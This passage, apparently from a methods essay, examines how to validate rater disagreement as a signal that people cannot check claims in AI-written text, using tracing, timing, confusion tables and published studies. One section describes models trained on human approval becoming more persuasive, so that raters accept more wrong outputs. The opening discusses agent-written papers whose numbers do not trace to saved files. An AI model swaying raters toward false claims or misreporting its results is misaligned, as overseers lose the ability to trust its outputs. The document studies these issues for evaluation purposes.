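People can do this kind of tracing consistently, at least for numbers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments, checking them against the files the agents had saved. A number was "traceable" if a file gave it for the quantity the paper described, "wrong source" if the files gave it only for something else, and "not found" if no file supported it. A fourth label covered numbers that weren't results, such as settings.

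Two people independently labelled 48 of these numbers. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.89 across the four categories and 0.96 on whether a number was traceable. These figures include four labels that the first person revised because they broke the written rules, each time to the label the second person had already chosen. Without the revisions, agreement was 0.75 and 0.83, which is still good. But when the first person relabelled 20 numbers from an earlier sample without seeing the original labels, agreement between the two sets was lower, at 0.56 and 0.69.

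Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agents' files but belonged to something else. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, but the closest match was a configuration setting. Searching for a number is therefore a poor test of whether the files support it. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered the papers' numbers, 88% of the altered values also appeared somewhere in the files. Someone who finds "6.5 million" in an engineering history still has to read the passage to see whether it refers to rivets in the Forth Bridge.

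A claim can also be checkable without being traceable. If an agent reports the result of the wrong experiment and the right result is in the files, the reported number isn't traceable, but a reader with the files can show that it is wrong. A researcher who counted every untraceable claim as uncheckable would again confuse errors with claims that can't be checked.

Stories are harder to trace than numbers. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compares scenes in model-written autobiography with a documented record of the person's life. Two people separately relabelled samples of 60 items, and their agreement with the original labels was only 0.39 and 0.57. Many of the disagreements were over whether an item had "weak" support or none, so checkers need a clear rule about how much indirect evidence counts as weak support.

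Software can trace far more claims than people can, but the result depends on which software is used. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) tested 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool with two automatic verifiers. One found no support for 28.8% of the claims and the other for 11.0%. Only 8.7% were unsupported according to both verifiers.

### An audit of a model-written encyclopedia

Tracing on a larger scale can show where uncheckable claims tend to occur. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in each article to new subjects. Subjects more links away from Bush tended to be more obscure, and Wikipedia covered fewer of them.

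Saeed and Razniewski took a sample of articles and had a language model extract up to ten claims from each. Their software looked for evidence using only the subject's name, so that nothing in the article could influence the search. The language model then judged whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The table gives the results for subjects that had a Wikipedia article:

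| Links from the first article | Subjects on Wikipedia | Claims supported | Claims refuted | Claims unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The unverifiable share rose from 4% to 43%, while the refuted share was 2.0% at one link and below 2% everywhere else. The first row covers only ten subjects. Refuting a claim takes evidence, just as supporting it does, so a false claim about a poorly documented subject would usually count as unverifiable. The audit therefore can't establish Saeed and Razniewski's conclusion that the model doesn't make more false claims about obscure subjects. They acknowledge in a companion paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), that the evidence can't separate real but obscure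 knowledge from plausible invention.

The companion paper also shows how much the result depends on the source. Wikipedia supported four of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and left the other six unresolved. A wider set of websites supported five of those.

One person reviewed 99 of the verdicts based on Wikipedia and 30 based on other websites, and agreed with roughly nine in ten of those labeled "supported" or "insufficient". But the reviewer saw each verdict before judging it, which may have encouraged agreement. In a validation study, people should give their own verdicts before they see the software's.

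The audit also suggests that the obscurity of a subject could be a cheap alternative to rater disagreement. If obscurity predicts uncheckable claims as well as disagreement among ten raters does, a developer has little reason to pay for the raters.

### Timing a well-equipped checker

Tracing shows whether the source contains the evidence, but not whether a rater could find it in two minutes. To estimate that, a researcher can time someone with good tools and sources. For example, an engineering historian reads the rivet claim, starts a clock and stops it when they find a passage that settles the claim. If the historian is still looking after an hour, the researcher records "more than an hour" rather than "one hour", since the claim might take a day or be impossible to settle.

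At least two people should check each claim and record how long it takes, because one of them may already know where to look. Each person should also get claims from many different outputs. Otherwise, a historian who has just found a bridge's opening date may still have the right book open when checking a claim about its rivets.

The time the historian takes to settle each claim allows a finer comparison than a yes-or-no label, because the researcher can see whether disagreement rises steadily with that time. These times don't apply directly to the raters, though, who lack the historian's knowledge and books.

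*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rates the effort of checking false articles on a five-point scale, which takes less work than timing the checks. The lowest score is for an article that someone could disprove within a minute, and the highest is for one with several claims that need an expert, some of which may be unverifiable. But the raters scored the text alone, without searching, because the scale measures how hard an article looks to check when an editor is choosing what to investigate. A claim that names a real institution may look easy to check but rest on a document that doesn't exist. A validation study therefore needs to measure how long checking takes, at least for a sample of claims.

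### Comparing true and false versions

The third criterion is D, the difference between how often raters accept the true version of a span and how often they accept the false one. The researcher should measure D with new raters from the same pool, giving them the same source and time limit as the original raters and showing each rater only one version of any span.

*DEER* (2025) describes making false versions of supported claims by reversing their meaning or changing their numbers. An automatic verifier judged 88.5% of these altered claims correctly, compared with 77.0% of the original test claims. Artificial errors may be easier to spot than a model's own, but a verifier that tended to reject claims would also do well on a set of false ones. If people also find artificial errors easier to spot, D will make claims look more checkable than they are.

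With ten raters per version, D is imprecise for a single span, but its average over 58 spans has a typical error of about 0.03 if the errors are independent. Researchers should therefore compare the average D of flagged and unflagged spans rather than rank individual spans. Tracing is still the better main criterion because D has a built-in link to disagreement.

### Asking a model what is checkable

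Asking a language model which claims people can check would be cheaper. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested a related judgment by having four models from three companies read individual conditions from sets of rules and decide whether a fixed procedure could settle each one. For example, a few lines of code can establish whether a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but deciding whether a disclosure is "adequate" takes judgment.

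On clear cases, the models agreed almost perfectly, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99. On 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which regulates US brokers, the kappas for pairs of models fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o classified 41 of these conditions as ones a fixed procedure could settle, while Llama 3.1 classified 145 that way. The order reversed on 73 conditions from the rules for an AI agent, where GPT-4o classified 62 that way and Llama 3.1 classified 48. A researcher therefore couldn't choose one model as the cautious option for every subject.

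Wording mattered too. When Rhodes reworded borderline conditions without changing their meaning, GPT-4o changed 44% of its answers, compared with 7% for control conditions. More detailed instructions made the models agree more often, but on the 71 conditions where this produced a new consensus, the consensus was right only 57.7% of the time. Answering "a procedure can settle it" every time would have scored 74.6%. (A language model had supplied the reference answers, so these percentages are approximate.)

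The four models are old by the standards of late 2026, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added was even more permissive. The task also differs from checking facts. A model that can read the raters' encyclopedia entry should more easily judge whether the entry gives a rivet count than whether a legal condition requires judgment. A model could reasonably propose labels for people to review, but the evidence is too weak to let it set the criterion alone.

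Another of Rhodes's experiments shows why the criterion has to be independent. Rhodes had software write a check for each condition and accepted the check if it reproduced a reference model's verdicts. This did little to identify conditions that a procedure could really settle, because the reference model shared the other models' blind spots. A second panel of ordinary raters could cause the same problem in a validation study if it shared the first panel's trust in precise numbers.

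### Working out how accurate the flags are

Suppose that tracing finds 60 of 200 spans uncheckable. Disagreement flags 30 of those 60, and 28 of the other 140:

| | Uncheckable | Checkable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 112 | 142 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of uncheckable spans that the signal flags:

30 / 60 = 50%.

Specificity is the share of checkable spans that it leaves alone:

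112 / 140 = 80%.

A developer with a list of flags will also want to know how many of them are right:

30 / 58 = 52%.

Overall, 30% of spans are uncheckable (the base rate), so picking spans at random would be right 30% of the time. A developer who sends the 58 flagged spans to an expert would include 30 uncheckable ones, compared with about 17 in a random 58. But the flags would miss half of the uncheckable spans, which make up 21% of the unflagged spans. In this example, a developer could use the signal to decide where to look first, but not to certify that the rest of an output is checkable.

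The 52% is also imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about 39% to 64% if the spans are treated as independent, and the correct interval is probably wider because spans from the same output resemble each other.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on the base rate. If only 20 of the 200 spans were uncheckable, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 10 correct flags and 36 false ones, so 22% would be right. *HALLMARK* (2026) describes the same problem for language models that check citations. These models are worth using mainly where bad citations are common or where people review the flags. A developer should not apply the 52% to a new subject without estimating how much of that subject raters can check.

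The researcher should make the same table for abstention and for confidence, to see how many each would have caught of the 30 spans that disagreement missed.

### Comparing true and false spans separately

The overall figures can't show whether disagreement responds to missing evidence or to errors. Suppose that 58 of the 200 spans are false, with 30 of them among the uncheckable spans and 28 among the checkable ones. Two very different signals would then produce exactly the same table of flags:

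| Spans | Number | Flagged if the signal responds to missing evidence | Flagged if the signal responds to errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncheckable and true | 30 | 15 (50%) | 0 |
| Uncheckable and false | 30 | 15 (50%) | 30 (100%) |
| Checkable and true | 112 | 22 (20%) | 0 |
| Checkable and false | 28 | 6 (21%) | 28 (100%) |
| All | 200 | 58 | 58 |

The signal that responds to errors flags every false span and no true ones. It seems to detect uncheckable spans only because half of them are false, compared with a fifth of the checkable ones. Among true spans alone, or false spans alone, it can't separate uncheckable spans from checkable ones. The signal that responds to missing evidence separates them equally well in both groups.

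True spans give the clearest test because they contain no errors for raters to notice. If raters disagree more about true spans they can't check than about true spans they can, the difference can't be due to how well they catch errors. A developer needs to find this difference before using disagreement to test whether a model's errors fall mainly where raters can't check.

For this comparison, someone has to find out whether each claim is true, using better sources than the raters had, such as an engineering history of the bridge. The comparison has to exclude claims that nobody can settle, so it shows only how well the signal detects claims that these raters cannot check but someone else can. If the model made too few errors of its own, planted errors like DeepFact's hidden test claims can supply more false spans.

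### Outputs from a model trained on approval

Wen and colleagues found that training a model on raters' approval can change how people rate its claims. This makes the signal harder to validate. If the trained model presents its rivet count more persuasively, raters may stop disagreeing about it even though their encyclopedia entry is no more help than before. A signal that worked on the earlier model could then fail on the trained one.

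One remedy is to compare ratings of the same claims from before and after the training. The developer gives the earlier and later models the same prompts, finds claims that both make and has people rate both wordings. The fact and the source are the same, so a consistent difference in the ratings must come from how the models present the claim. But the earlier model may not mention rivets, and the comparison can't cover kinds of claims that the model started making only after training.

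The developer could instead give each type of content a fixed score. Before training, a researcher measures how often raters can check dates, quantities, quotations and so on, and every later claim gets the score for its type. Persuasive wording can't change such a score. But the types may be too broad to be useful, since a type such as numbers would include both "1890" and "6.5 million rivets". The encyclopedia audit suggests that types should also take account of how obscure the subject is. Simple features of the text may add little. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested six, including rare words and hedging, and found that only length had a statistically significant association with human disagreement.

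Fixed scores are probably more reliable for ranking types than for estimating exact rates. The two verifiers in *The Wisdom of the Loudest* both found the most unsupported claims in finance, but one put the share at 37.5% and the other at 13.5%. Fixed scores would also not reflect a change within a type, such as a model learning to give impressive numbers that nobody can look up.

Raters whose judgments played no part in the training protect against a model that has learned the habits of particular people. They protect less against cues that persuade almost everyone. The raters in Wen and colleagues' study gave no live feedback during training, but they still accepted more wrong outputs after training than before.

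Matched outputs seem to be the best of these remedies for testing the signal, especially if fresh raters judge them. The raters should see earlier and later outputs in random order, without knowing which is which, while checkers trace the claims in both. If raters disagree more on uncheckable claims in the earlier outputs but not in the later ones, the developer should stop relying on disagreement as a signal for the trained model. Fixed scores are a fallback for claims that nobody has time to rate.

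### What published studies have tested

No published study appears to have run this whole test on spans, but several have run parts of it. *SpanUQ* (2026) has a similar design, but it flags a span when a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Five people then checked 2,000 spans against references. Of the 291 flagged spans, 77.7% were wrong, compared with 8.6% of the unflagged ones, so the flags caught about 61% of the errors. The study measured whether spans were wrong, not whether people could check them, and it can't be used to test disagreement between people because each person judged different spans.

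Jain and colleagues collected more of the necessary data. Their raters judged 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models, with an average of 5.5 usable ratings per sentence, and could answer "Can't confidently assess". A separate group of more reliable raters supplied the correct labels. Those labels show whether a sentence was accurate, but not whether the first group could check it. Jain and colleagues also counted every "Can't confidently assess" as a mistake and combined "unsupported" with "inaccurate". Tracing each sentence to evidence would provide the missing measure of whether raters could check it.

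Other studies compare people's confidence with their agreement. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) reports agreement of 0.72 on sentence labels, and 0.86 on the 82% of sentences where both people were highly confident. Agreement was higher when people were confident, but ambiguous wording could lower both.

*VeriTrail* (2025) comes closest to the full test. Four paid raters judged 560 claims from a model's answers to questions about the news. They saw only nine or ten articles for each claim and could mark themselves uncertain. One of the researchers judged the same claims with access to all the articles. Agreement among all five people was 0.68 on claims where nobody was uncertain and 0.38 on claims where at least one person was.

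The researcher also found that checking 13% of the claims, about 73, required articles that the four raters didn't have. This is an independent measure of what those raters could check. *VeriTrail* reports how agreement varied with uncertainty, but not whether the four raters disagreed, abstained or felt uncertain more often on those claims than on the others. That comparison would be a small version of the whole test, using existing ratings.
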